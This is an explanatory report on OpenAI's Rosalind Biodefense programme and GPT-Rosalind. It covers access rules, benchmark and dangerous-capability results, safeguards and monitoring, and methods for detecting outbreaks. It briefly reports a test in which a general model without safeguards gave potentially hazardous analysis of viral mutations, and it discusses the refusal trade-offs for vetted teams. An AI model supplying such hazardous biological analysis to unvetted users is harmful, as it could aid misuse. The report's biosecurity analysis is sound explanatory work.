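# Rosalind Biodefense and public health: outbreak detection, spread modelling and emergency planning with GPT-Rosalind

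## What Rosalind Biodefense offers and what it was said to do

OpenAI launched the Rosalind Biodefense programme on 29 May 2026. The programme gives outside developers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a language model that OpenAI trained further for the life sciences and releases only to organisations it has vetted. In return, the developers build tools against epidemics and other biological threats. On the same day, OpenAI opened the model to selected US government and allied partners.

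The announcement and the press coverage repeatedly mentioned three public-health tasks: detecting outbreaks early, modelling how a disease spreads, and planning the emergency response.

### The three tasks and some basic terms

Detecting an outbreak early means noticing an unusual cluster of illness or an unexpected pathogen before it has spread widely. Modelling spread means using equations or simulations to estimate how many people are infected now, how many will be later, and what would change that later number. Planning the emergency response means deciding who does what, and with which staff, beds and supplies, ideally before the emergency but often during it.

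Most models of spread depend on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, 100 infected people infect 200, who infect 400. If R is 0.8, the same 100 infect 80, who infect 64, and the outbreak dies out. Outbreak control therefore aims to push R below 1 and keep it there.

Medical countermeasures are vaccines, drugs and diagnostic tests. Non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) are measures against spread other than drugs or vaccines, such as isolation, masks or cleaner indoor air. NPIs matter most at the start of an outbreak of a new disease, when there is usually no vaccine.

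### GPT-Rosalind and why OpenAI restricts it

OpenAI released the first GPT-Rosalind on 16 April 2026 and named it after Rosalind Franklin, whose research helped reveal the structure of DNA. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) presents it as a reasoning model for biology, drug discovery and translational medicine (turning laboratory findings into treatments), and does not mention outbreaks. OpenAI tuned the model for chemistry, protein engineering and genomics, and for using scientific software and databases in long tasks that involve searching the literature, interpreting sequences, analysing data and proposing experiments. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna.

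A second version, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, followed on 3 June. According to its safety document, OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company made it by further training GPT-5.5, its general flagship model, and the two have comparable capabilities outside biology. This matters for public health because fitting an epidemic curve is mostly statistics and programming, and drafting a hospital plan is mostly reading and writing. It is far from obvious that extra training on molecules helps with either.

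The case for restricting the model is that much of what helps a scientist stop a pathogen could also help someone make or spread one. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, its application form for vetted use of its ordinary models, that capabilities that speed up work on therapies and diagnostics could also facilitate harmful biological activity. The form directs anyone who needs the most capable biology models to GPT-Rosalind. OpenAI was already acting on this concern in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities.

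OpenAI restricts use of the model through what it calls trusted access. Organisations must apply, and OpenAI judges whether they do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have their own controls against misuse, and keep the model in a secure environment that only approved staff can reach. At first, only enterprise customers in the United States qualified.

### Two routes into the model

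The May announcement, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, set up two routes.

Rosalind Biodefense proper is the route for developers. OpenAI pays for their use of the model and adds unspecified "launch support". The areas it listed for them are epidemiological modelling, early detection, screening, preparedness, NPIs and other capabilities relevant to public health. (Screening here includes checks on orders for synthetic DNA, which is the business of Fourth Eon Biosecurity, one of the first developers in the programme.)

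Government partners with an approved public-health or biodefence mission get trusted access to the model for their own staff. OpenAI listed early warning systems, outbreak response planning, diagnostics, preparedness and medical countermeasure development as uses for them. Its list for developers names epidemiological modelling but not outbreak response planning. OpenAI offered both lists as examples, so they don't show that either use is limited to one group.

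In *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*, an article for the trade magazine R&D World, Brian Buntz (2026) reported that OpenAI had briefed the White House and several federal agencies and was moving to bring public-health agencies on board. A little over a week before the launch, President Trump had postponed an executive order that would have created a government review of the most powerful models before release, so OpenAI was setting its own terms for early government access. It was also offering help with emergency planning while the president's 2027 budget request proposed cutting the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response, the federal health department's emergency arm, by $356 million and ending the Hospital Preparedness Program. The request spared work on medical countermeasures.

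### OpenAI's wording and the press's

In OpenAI's account, developers build the outbreak detection tool, and qualified government teams apply GPT-Rosalind to their response plans. Some coverage left out the developers and government teams. The news site NewsBytes, for instance, described GPT-Rosalind itself as a model for spotting outbreaks, tracking their spread and suggesting emergency plans. Buntz distinguished the model from the tools, writing that the programme sponsors developers' access "so they can build pandemic-preparedness and biosecurity tools".

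The difference between an outbreak detector and a model that others may build into one determines what would count as evidence. A language model takes in text or data and returns text or code. On its own it has no feed of clinic reports, no sewage samples, and nobody to call the district hospital when something looks wrong. A detection system needs those things, plus a rule for when to raise the alarm, and the language model may be a small part of the whole. If OpenAI had built an outbreak detector, one could ask how many outbreaks it caught, how early, and with how many false alarms. For a model that others may build into a detector, nobody can answer those questions until someone finishes a tool and runs it. Even then, a good or poor result could come from the data as easily as from the model.

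Buntz cites a parallel case from February 2026, when OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that an automated laboratory driven by GPT-5 had cut the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells, by about 40%. The setup also included lab automation, access to the literature and people who prepared the samples, so the figure reflects the whole setup more than the model. Any future claim that GPT-Rosalind "detected" an outbreak will likewise need to be read as a result of the whole setup more than of the model.

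OpenAI wrote that it was extending access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which works to speed up the development of vaccines against epidemics. Buntz's coverage was careful but went a little further, stating that CEPI "is applying" the model to that work, although an organisation can have access for months before it uses a model.

### What applicants must show

OpenAI's application form, *Rosalind Biodefense Program*, is more specific than the announcement. Universities, nonprofits, government-affiliated groups, small and mid-sized companies and other qualified research teams may apply from any country, with either an existing tool or an idea for a new one. OpenAI is especially interested in projects where the model would improve the speed, quality or scale of research. Its examples include reviewing literature, building models, running simulations, supporting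 decisions and making data from different sources compatible.

A strong proposal, by OpenAI's account, explains:

- the problem, and why AI is useful for it
- what the team will build or study
- what success would look like
- how the team will conduct the project responsibly

Applicants also describe their security and access controls, their team's readiness, and their budget, including what they could do at different funding levels. OpenAI does not state the total funding or the number of places. It reviews proposals as they arrive and gives no detailed feedback on those it rejects, but teams can revise and resubmit.

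Asking applicants to define success in advance is a good idea because it gives outsiders a standard for judging the finished tool, if they ever get to see it. The form's requirements on sharing are fairly demanding. Applicants must say how they will make their results available, every project should aim at licensing or distribution "for maximal public benefit and sharing", and OpenAI gives priority to teams with a clear plan for this. Teams are also encouraged to share findings early, but the form does not require them to report a tool that did not work.

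*GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, an OpenAI help page from autumn 2026, allows use through the API (the interface by which a developer's own software calls the model) only for approved internal tools. It rules out customer-facing products and any service that gives outside users access to the model. These general rules could be a problem for the developer of an outbreak-warning tool, who would normally want health departments to use it. Sponsored developers may work under different terms, or they may be able to share their tools' output and the code around the model without sharing the model itself, but the help page lists no exception for them.

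The value of the sponsorship can be estimated from OpenAI's prices. *OpenAI全新生命科学模型曝光，或瞄准AI制药* (BioTender, 2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's price list, gave the October rates as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. A token is a word or part of one. At that rate, feeding the model 10,000 news reports of 1,000 tokens each would cost about $50. Long analyses by agents would cost much more. For a team that mainly wants to scan text for signs of disease, the approval is probably worth more than the money.

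### The June action plan

In June 2026 OpenAI put the programme inside a larger strategy. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes GPT-Rosalind and Rosalind Biodefense as the first implementation of a plan against biological threats, by which it means natural outbreaks and accidental releases as well as deliberate misuse. The plan has five parts:

1. **Trusted access.** OpenAI will widen access for vetted defenders and keep the power to narrow or revoke it. A separate government pathway covers bounded projects with authorised users, and experts review the scientific output.
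2. **Medical countermeasures.** OpenAI will support research on them where expert partners can check the results.
3. **Early warning.** OpenAI will support systems that help expert teams notice and interpret biological signals sooner.
4. **Diagnostics, preparedness and response.** Epidemiological modelling and NPIs sit here, along with emergency planning. The NPIs that OpenAI names include better respiratory protection, clean-air technology and infection-control practices.
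5. **Measurement.** OpenAI will help measure where AI improves defence and where it raises the risk of misuse.

Approved uses exclude dangerous gain-of-function research, broadly meaning experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful.

The plan is written almost entirely in the future tense and contains no deadlines, budgets or numerical targets, so it is best read as a statement of intent. Its fifth part is the most useful for judging the rest. In it, OpenAI calls for measurements that "distinguish promising demonstrations from validated progress" and commits to running pilots with domain experts and measuring real-world effects. OpenAI also writes that its work should be judged by outcomes such as earlier warning and faster scientific response, which are the right tests and much harder to pass than a benchmark.

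### From April to December 2026

The model changed several times during the year, so a statement about "GPT-Rosalind" from the spring may not apply to the version a partner used in the autumn.

- **16 April:** OpenAI releases the first GPT-Rosalind as a research preview, to qualified enterprise customers in the United States.
- **29 May:** It launches Rosalind Biodefense and opens the government route.
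- **June:** GPT-Rosalind-5.5 appears on 3 June. With OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* the company extends access to eligible organisations worldwide. The action plan comes out the same month.
- **11 September:** OpenAI ends the research preview. Vetting stays, and published prices apply from 5 October.
- **15 October:** OpenAI's *Bringing GPT-Rosalind to academic research labs* introduces sponsored access for eligible university laboratories.
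- **30 October:** The company publishes OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), the safety document for the newest version.

By autumn OpenAI had also split access into two tiers. Rosalind Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and writing scientific code. It uses the 5.5 model and has stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research covers what OpenAI calls frontier biological work, and only a limited set of organisations in that tier can use the newest model. Much of outbreak modelling and emergency planning looks closer to the Discovery description, but OpenAI's help page does not link the biodefence programme to either tier.

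The academic plan is no substitute for Rosalind Biodefense because it is open only to laboratories at US universities and, according to OpenAI, includes no API access. A laboratory could use the model for its own analyses but could not connect it to a surveillance system.

OpenAI does not seem to have announced any change to the biodefence programme's terms since May. In early December its product page, *Rosalind*, still advertised the programme to trusted developers and public-health teams, with early detection, preparedness, diagnostics, response and medical countermeasures as the focus areas. Epidemiological modelling, first on the developers' list in May, is no longer named there, though the list is short and the application form still includes it. The workflows the page describes in detail are all laboratory and drug-discovery work, covering sequencing data, biological targets, proteins,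 candidate molecules, experiments and the evidence behind them. OpenAI recommends the model for bioinformaticians, computational biologists and biologists in early drug discovery, and does not mention epidemiologists.

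## What GPT-Rosalind has been tested on

OpenAI has published scores for GPT-Rosalind on tests of drug chemistry, genomics, laboratory work and general life-science research. None of the published tests covers detecting outbreaks, forecasting epidemics or planning an emergency response. The scores are still somewhat relevant to those tasks because some of the tests require skills that epidemiologists use, such as statistics on messy data. OpenAI also ran its general model, GPT-5.5, on the same questions, so the two models can be compared.

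### The four benchmarks of June 2026

OpenAI reported results for GPT-Rosalind-5.5, the June model, on four benchmarks of useful ability, all designed by OpenAI. Each percentage is the share of tasks the model got right on its first attempt.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | Tokens used, against GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Read chemical structures, predict how a drug will behave, choose how to improve it | 27.5% | 25.1% | 7% fewer |
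| GeneBench | Plan and carry out a long analysis of biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% | 31% fewer |
| LabWorkBench | Work out how a change to a laboratory protocol affects the result | 63.2% | 55.8% | 5% fewer |
| LifeSciBench | Answer realistic requests from working scientists | 63.4% | 58.8% | 3% more |

MedChemBench covers a drug's potency and toxicity, how the body absorbs and breaks it down, and how a chemist could make it. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?*, published with the benchmark in November, places it in early drug discovery. That is relevant to medical countermeasures but not to outbreak detection, spread modelling or emergency planning.

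LabWorkBench tests laboratory bench work using real protocols and unpublished data, so the model cannot have memorised the answers. GPT-Rosalind's largest lead in the table, 7.4 points, is on this benchmark.

GeneBench is the closest of the four tests to epidemic modelling. The model gets a dataset and has to plan an analysis, check the data's quality, fit a statistical model, correct for errors and reach an answer that could guide a decision. *LifeSciBench*, by Liu, Ho and colleagues, describes GeneBench's problems as involving noisy data and confounding, where a hidden factor creates a misleading association. Outbreak analysts do similar work with case counts instead of genetic data. GPT-Rosalind's lead on GeneBench was 1.2 points, the smallest of the four, and OpenAI's system card gives no margin of error, so the lead could be noise.

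On its product page, OpenAI advertises a much larger number for GeneBench, a 53.7% increase in "performance per token". Dividing the June scores by the June token counts gives exactly that figure, and the same calculation reproduces the page's figures for the other three benchmarks. The increase combines a 1.2-point rise in accuracy with a 31% cut in tokens. Using fewer tokens would save money for a team that runs the model every day, but it doesn't mean the model solves many more problems. The match also shows that the advertised gains are for the June model, not its October successor.

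### Inside LifeSciBench

LifeSciBench is the broadest of the four benchmarks and the likeliest place for a public-health task to turn up. In June OpenAI divided it into six kinds of work:

- **Evidence handling:** extracting and comparing findings from papers, figures and data.
- **Analysis:** statistical and computational work on experimental data.
- **Design and optimisation:** designing molecules, experiments and protocols.
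- **Scientific reasoning:** explaining mechanisms and weighing hypotheses.
- **Validation and operations:** troubleshooting, quality control, feasibility and operational planning.
- **Translation and communication:** connecting laboratory findings to patients, and explaining results to a given audience.

The later paper by Liu and colleagues splits the last of these in two, which makes seven. It also sorts the 750 tasks into seven subject areas: genomics, medicinal chemistry, proteins, cell biology, laboratory assays, bioinformatics, and clinical and translational science. Epidemiology and public health are not among them. The "operational planning" category is about whether experiments and drug programmes are feasible, rather than emergency planning. The 173 scientists who wrote the tasks all had doctorates and at least two years in the biotechnology or pharmaceutical industry.

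Each task is marked against an average of 25 criteria, each worth points, and a model passes if it earns at least 70% of the points. The model can browse the internet but gets one attempt and cannot ask questions. In one task, it reviews a study that compared DNA from 80 patients with a liver disease and 40 healthy people. The researchers had processed patients and healthy people in unevenly mixed batches, then corrected for the batches without accounting for who was ill. Identifying the faulty correction earns 5 of the 68 points. An epidemiologist would look for the same mistake, but most of the other points require knowledge of one type of DNA chip.

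Of the published tasks, this liver study is the closest to epidemiology. The other five cover choosing a therapy for cervical cancer, joining DNA fragments, identifying an unknown piece of DNA, judging a set of brain-cell markers, and weighing evidence for an Alzheimer's antibody. Only six of the 750 tasks have been published, and some of the rest may well involve infectious disease. They are unlikely to add up to a test of outbreak work, since the benchmark has no category for it. Liu and colleagues also excluded or restricted content that could create biological safety risks if it spread, which probably affected tasks about pathogens most.

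OpenAI has published two sets of LifeSciBench results. The system card of 3 June reports scores of 63.4% for GPT-Rosalind-5.5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.5. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) gave pass rates of 36.1% and 25.7%, the same as in the paper. OpenAI does not explain the difference, but it may have changed the tasks or the pass mark in between. The later figures are better to use because the paper explains how the team produced them. In those results, GPT-Rosalind also scored well above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (23.6%) and xAI's Grok 4.3 (13.0%).

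The breakdown of the later figures is more useful for public health than the total:

| Type of task | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 45.1% | 29.9% |
| With attached files or links | 28.1% | 21.9% |
| Translation | 57.7% | 36.8% |
| Scientific communication (nine tasks) | 71.1% | 56.3% |
| Handling uncertainty and caveats | 44.8% | 29.3% |

GPT-Rosalind also passed only 30.3% of analysis tasks and 14.8% of those that required a numerical answer. Outbreak data usually arrive as files, and a forecast is a set of numbers, so these weaknesses would matter most in modelling. OpenAI points out that strict marking of exact answers may explain part of the gap. The gains in communication and handling uncertainty look more helpful for response planning, if they carry over from biology to planning hospital beds and staffing.

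On 109 tasks, GPT-Rosalind typically earned at least half the points but passed less than a fifth of the time. It produced plausible partial answers that missed a constraint, used the wrong evidence or left a calculation unfinished. This is worrying for emergency planning because a tired reader could easily miss such errors in a plan.

OpenAI built the benchmark and three of the five models compared, so it is fair to ask how far to trust the results. The tasks seem sound. They were reviewed by 453 scientists who had not written them, and in more than 96% of ratings the reviewers agreed that the tasks were realistic and useful. The marking is harder to assess, because Liu and colleagues say they checked automated marks against experts' marks but do not report how often the two agreed. They also caution that the benchmark does not measure a model's effect on live research.

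### Tests of dangerous ability

OpenAI ran a second group of tests to see how much the model could help someone cause harm. GPT-5.5 Pro, the third model in this comparison, is GPT-5.5 with roughly ten times as much computing power.

| Test | GPT-Rosalind-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 36.4% | 37.3% | 36.7% |
| Fixing errors in unpublished protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 53.3% | 44.1% | 49.6% |
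| Knowledge relevant to making biological weapons | 81.1% | 78.3% | 81.7% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 51.2% | 53.7% | 55.3% |
| Picking out the one protein in five that binds its target | 3.1% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Designing DNA that binds gene-regulating proteins | 13.6% | 13.8% | 16.5% |

The last two results are far below 50% and 80%, the levels that OpenAI had set as a cause for concern. Overall, the company rated the model "High" in biological and chemical capability, the same as GPT-5.5 and below "Critical", the top level.

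TroubleshootingBench illustrates dual use, OpenAI's reason for restricting the model. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols from their own laboratories and added realistic mistakes for the model to find. GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.5 by about 9 points. OpenAI counts this lead as a risk, but counts the model's lead on LabWorkBench, which also involves troubleshooting real protocols, as a benefit.

The virology result is odder because OpenAI offers GPT-Rosalind for biodefence, yet GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored below the general model. OpenAI explains that it did not specifically train the model on virology. The test is about failed laboratory experiments, so it is weak evidence of how well the model handles surveillance. The score is still a reason not to assume that a life-sciences model is an expert on viruses.

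### GPT-Rosalind-6

In the safety addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6, OpenAI again reports useful ability in medicinal chemistry, genomics and quantitative biology, and applied life-science research. The addendum no longer has a separate section on LabWorkBench, and it still has none on outbreaks, forecasting or response planning.

The larger change is in the tests of dangerous ability. OpenAI kept the two protocol tests, the knowledge test and the virology test, and replaced the protein-binding and DNA-design tests with four new ones. They are on:

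- the outer shells of AAV, a small virus that gene therapists use to deliver DNA
- the function of SHP2, a human signalling protein
- coronaviruses' entry into cells through ACE2, the receptor that the COVID-19 virus uses
- the joint evolution of plasmids (small loops of DNA in bacteria) and the viruses that infect bacteria

The coronavirus test is the closest thing to a public-health question in either safety document. When a new coronavirus is found in bats or wastewater, officials want to know whether it can enter human cells. OpenAI classifies it as a test of dangerous capabilities, which is reasonable because someone trying to make a virus more infectious would want to know the same thing.

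The June scores may not hold for GPT-Rosalind-6, but they remain current for Rosalind Discovery, the everyday tier, which still uses the 5.5 model.

### Would a general model do as well?

A good general model would probably do about as well as GPT-Rosalind on most work on spread models and response plans. This is an inference from indirect evidence, because OpenAI has not published a comparison of the two on outbreak data. Such a test would be easy to run on a past epidemic, and researchers have tested other language models on forecasting.

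The main evidence is OpenAI's own statement that the two models are comparable outside biology, where most work on epidemic curves and hospital plans lies. GeneBench results also support this, since the extra training in biology raised accuracy by about one point in the test most like outbreak analysis.

General models have also improved since June. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported in November that general GPT-6 models had designed proteins and laboratory tests had found evidence of binding across five targets. OpenAI tuned GPT-Rosalind partly for protein engineering. If a general model can do that, the case for a specialised model in epidemiology, where OpenAI has shown no special strength, is even weaker. A team in the Discovery tier would be using a specialised version of GPT-5.5 when general models a generation newer were available.

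OpenAI's newer biology tests don't fill the gap for general models either. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 routine laboratory tasks in November. The same month, Turner (2026) covered the biology tests for GPT-6.2, a general model, in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. In one test, the model estimates how likely 21 unpublished experiments are to support a hypothesis. In another it develops new methods for computational biology, and in a third it runs a simulated laboratory. A health department choosing a model would learn little from these tests about how well it handles outbreaks.

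The case for using GPT-Rosalind in public health is strongest for work that involves genetics. Sequencing a pathogen can show what it is, whether two patients belong to the same chain of infection, and whether a mutation might stop a test or vaccine from working. OpenAI lists sequencing analysis and protein analysis among the model's supported uses. An early-warning system that reads all the genetic material in sewage would need this analysis every day. The model's 10-point lead on LifeSciBench, much larger than its lead on GeneBench, also suggests that the extra training helps with tasks that need biological judgement.

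Some of that advantage comes from tools, though. OpenAI built two plugins for Codex, its coding agent, that connect a model to biological databases and sequencing software. Both are available to all Codex users, so a team could try the same sequencing workflow with a general model first.

A better reason to want GPT-Rosalind may be that it is less likely to refuse biology questions. OpenAI trained the June model not to refuse sophisticated biology queries, whereas it trained GPT-5.5 to be more cautious. The *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* by SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risk, found that without OpenAI's added safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes gave potentially hazardous information, such as analysis of the pandemic potential of different viral mutations. It is sensible to keep this from the public, but a surveillance team needs it when a new variant appears, and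 a general model with its safeguards on may decline to help. A vetted surveillance team could therefore benefit from GPT-Rosalind even if a general model were equally skilled.

### Safeguards and the dual-use problem

OpenAI called trusted access the primary safeguard for GPT-Rosalind-5.5. Approved customers must also guard against misuse by insiders. The model still refuses malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. Automated classifiers and, in some cases, specialists look for misuse, and OpenAI can narrow or revoke a customer's access.

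The June model lacked the automated monitors that OpenAI's widely available flagship models have to block unsafe output as it is produced. OpenAI could therefore detect a dangerous answer and close the account only after the user had received the answer. Whether this is acceptable depends mostly on how well customers are vetted and whether only their staff have access to their passwords. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group judged the plan sufficient.

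OpenAI's general reply to the dual-use concern is that defenders should get the benefits of AI in biology while access to harmful capabilities stays limited. *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* commits the company to prevention rather than waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be. When OpenAI announced Rosalind Biodefense in May, it also promised to widen access "in step with appropriate safeguards".

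There is a good argument for restricting the model by user instead of by topic. A health agency and an attacker could ask the same question about which mutations help a virus spread, so a filter based only on the question would either block the agency or help the attacker. Vetting users can distinguish between the two. But a policy of prevention is somewhat at odds with monitoring that can act only after the model has answered. With the June model, nearly all the prevention happened before the customer got access.

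OpenAI seems to have adjusted this for GPT-Rosalind-6. Vetting remains, but a section on "model behavior and system safeguards" has replaced the June document's section on "model-level boundaries". "System safeguards" usually means protections around the model, which could include the real-time blocking that the June version lacked. If so, an overly cautious blocker would deny public-health teams some of the answers that made the specialised model worth applying for.

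## Detecting outbreaks early

An outbreak usually begins with a few ill people whose cases nobody has connected, and it is easiest to stop while there are few enough of them to isolate. *Mapping America's Biosurveillance*, a guide to US programmes by the think tank IFP, distinguishes early warning from biosurveillance, the broader routine of tracking disease in people, animals, plants and the environment. A country can be good at one and poor at the other. A weekly count of flu cases, for example, helps a hospital plan for winter but won't reveal a new virus.

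### From first signal to response

A warning usually goes through five steps:

1. **A signal appears.** A patient visits a clinic, a local newspaper reports unexplained deaths, or traces of a virus enter the sewers.
2. **Software or a person flags it.** A count rises above its usual range, or a doctor finds a case odd enough to phone the health department.
3. **An analyst checks it.** The cause may be a duplicate report, a change in how a hospital records visits, or ordinary flu.
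4. **A laboratory confirms it.** Staff take samples and test them.
5. **Someone acts.** Officials isolate patients, trace their contacts and warn hospitals.

The US response to H5N1 bird flu followed this pattern. *Public Health Preparedness* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) monitored emergency-department data near infected cattle herds. The data could show only that more people than usual had flu-like symptoms, so when flu activity looked unusually high, CDC staff contacted state or local authorities to find out whether H5N1 was the cause.

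For the last step, CDC uses the Health Alert Network, a messaging system that reaches more than a million clinicians, laboratory staff, officials and emergency responders. CDC used it on 8 May 2026 to warn about Andes virus, the only hantavirus known to spread between people, after eight cases and three deaths among people on a cruise ship in the South Atlantic.

*Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), defines the "detection interval" as the time between a pathogen's emergence and awareness that officials can act on. This is a good measure for any new tool because it covers every step in between. Software that flags a signal one day sooner but adds two days of checking makes the interval a day longer.

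### What each kind of data can and cannot show

**Case reports** come from doctors and laboratories, which must report certain diseases to their state or local health department. About 3,000 health departments collect these reports and voluntarily send CDC their cases of 120 nationally notifiable diseases. The reports are fairly reliable because someone has usually made a diagnosis. But they arrive late because diagnosis takes time, and they are of little help with a disease that has no name or test yet.

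**Syndromic surveillance** counts symptoms instead of diagnoses. CDC's programme receives visit data in near real time from more than 85% of non-federal emergency departments. The method can detect an unidentified illness, but only after enough ill people have gone to hospital. It also works poorly for a new disease that resembles a common one. COVID-19 reached the United States at the height of the flu season, when hospitals did not routinely test patients with flu-like symptoms for flu. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues explain that the early cases went unnoticed amid the normal winter rise in such symptoms.

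Even for ordinary flu, the accuracy of such data varies a lot. *Syndromic Surveillance*, a review of these systems, describes a study that compared several data sources during an influenza A epidemic. Emergency-department visits picked up 81% of real flu activity (their sensitivity), while children's referrals with flu-like symptoms picked up only 32%. Emergency visits had a specificity of 75%, so they gave a false alarm about a quarter of the time when there was no epidemic.

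CDC officials, outside experts and public-health associations told GAO that surveillance still relies on "astute clinicians" who notice something strange and report it by phone. Those calls can arrive sooner than syndromic data or case reports.

**Event-based surveillance** means searching news, official announcements, social media and rumours for signs of an outbreak. HealthMap, ProMED and Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network are long-running examples. CDC has its own team for this, and the Department of Homeland Security uses BioFeeds software to label articles and blogs by type of threat. A journalist can report a strange illness in a town that has no laboratory. But a hundred articles may describe the same three patients, and places without a free press may produce none.

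Event-based surveillance is also a partial check on governments that are slow to report outbreaks. International rules require a country to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency, but nobody can enforce them. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues regard China's delay in reporting COVID-19 as a predictable result of this lack of enforcement.

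**Wastewater testing** covers everyone whose toilet drains to the sampling site, including people who have no symptoms or never see a doctor. During the pandemic, genetic traces of the COVID-19 virus appeared in sewage four to seven days before clinical cases rose. CDC now receives data each week from about 1,500 sites covering more than 140 million people, or roughly 42% of the US population. Much of that coverage comes from a small number of large city treatment plants, so extending it to rural areas would require many more sites per million people.

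A wastewater result doesn't show who is infected, so the health department still has to find the patients. Most sites also use PCR, a test that looks for the genetic signature of a pathogen chosen in advance. A laboratory that tests only for the pathogens on CDC's priority list will miss any others. In March 2026 the list was COVID-19, influenza A, H5 bird flu, RSV (a common respiratory virus), mpox and measles.

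BioWatch is a US network of about 600 air samplers set up in 2003 to detect biological attacks. It tests only for specific known agents at fixed, mostly outdoor locations. Results take 12 to 36 hours, and the network played no part in detecting COVID-19.

**Metagenomic sequencing** reads all the genetic material in a sample, so a laboratory doesn't have to choose a pathogen in advance. The laboratory breaks the material into short fragments and reads them. Software then removes human sequences, matches the rest against databases of known organisms and compares the result with what that site normally contains. This can reveal a virus that is new to the site or that matches nothing in the databases.

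The method costs much more than PCR, and analysts need repeated samples from the same place to learn what is normal there. It also picks up human DNA, which makes privacy rules necessary. When it finds an unfamiliar sequence, someone still has to work out whether it comes from something that infects people. CDC's network mostly uses PCR for now, but Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the method at every US wastewater site within five years.

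### The false-alarm problem

Real outbreaks are rare compared with events that look a bit like them, so even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose a health agency receives 10,000 signals a week, of which 10 are real. Its software catches 90% of the real ones and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It therefore finds 9 real signals, misses one, and raises about 100 false alarms (1% of 9,990). The positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are real, is 9 of 109, or about 8%.

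The general formula is:

PPV = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

Here s is the share of real signals the system catches, f is the share of other signals it wrongly flags, and p is the share of all signals that are real. In the example p is only 0.001, so f matters far more than s. The table shows what happens when the agency changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Real signals found | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
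|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Catch every real signal | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Wrongly flag 0.1% instead of 1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Search only a high-risk group of 1,000 signals, 8 of them real | 7 | 10 | 42% |
| Add a second, independent check that passes 90% of real signals and 10% of false ones | 8 | 10 | 45% |

Catching more real outbreaks barely changes the share of alarms that are real. Cutting the false-alarm rate raises that share a great deal, but it is hard to do without missing more outbreaks.

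CDC looked for H5N1 near infected herds, where the risk was higher. An agency that searches this way misses signals elsewhere, so in the table it finds about 7 of the 10 real signals instead of 9.

A second check works only if its errors have different causes from those of the first. A rise in emergency visits and a positive wastewater sample from the same city are much closer to independent evidence than two news stories copied from the same agency report, which count as a single piece of evidence.

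False alarms also take up staff time. If an analyst needs two hours to check each alarm, 109 alarms take 218 hours, more than a week's work for five full-time people. About 11 of every 12 checks will find nothing, and analysts who keep finding nothing tend to check less carefully.

The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much disruption each one causes. *The Medicine Quality Monitoring Globe* describes a system that searches news for reports of fake and substandard medicines. Its developers set the software to catch about 90% of relevant articles because they considered missing an article worse than having to relabel an irrelevant one. That setting is easy to justify when a mistake takes up a minute of an analyst's time, but it would be a poor choice for an alarm that closes an airport.

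Error rates can also change after a system goes into use. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated flu activity from Google searches. It matched past flu data well, but it underestimated the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 it estimated roughly twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as CDC recorded. People search for flu when it is in the news as well as when they are ill, and Google kept changing its search engine. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015. A language model that reads news or social media could go wrong in the same way, so its operators would need to keep comparing its alarms with clinic and laboratory results.

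### What OpenAI proposes, and where a language model could help

The early-warning part of OpenAI's June action plan lists metagenomic sequencing as a possible application, along with three kinds of analysis.

The plan proposes **anomaly detection** across structured and unstructured data. Structured data are tables of numbers, such as daily emergency visits. Ordinary statistical methods already work reasonably well on these, for example by raising an alarm when a count exceeds a limit based on previous years. Unstructured data include doctors' notes and news articles, which a language model could turn into counts for the statistical software to use.

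It also proposes **triage of pathogen and sequence information**, or sorting sequences by how urgently an expert should look at them. Specialised software is better than a language model at matching millions of fragments against a database, but a model could run that software, explain the fragments that match nothing and suggest a test to confirm what they are. GPT-Rosalind's training in genomics should help with this.

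Finally, OpenAI proposes **synthesis** of clinical, genomic, agricultural, environmental and open-source indicators (publicly available information, such as news). Suppose a clinic sees several farmworkers with red eyes, a nearby dairy reports sick cows and the town's wastewater contains H5. A doctor, a vet and a sewage laboratory might each dismiss the one sign they saw, but anyone who saw all three would order a test.

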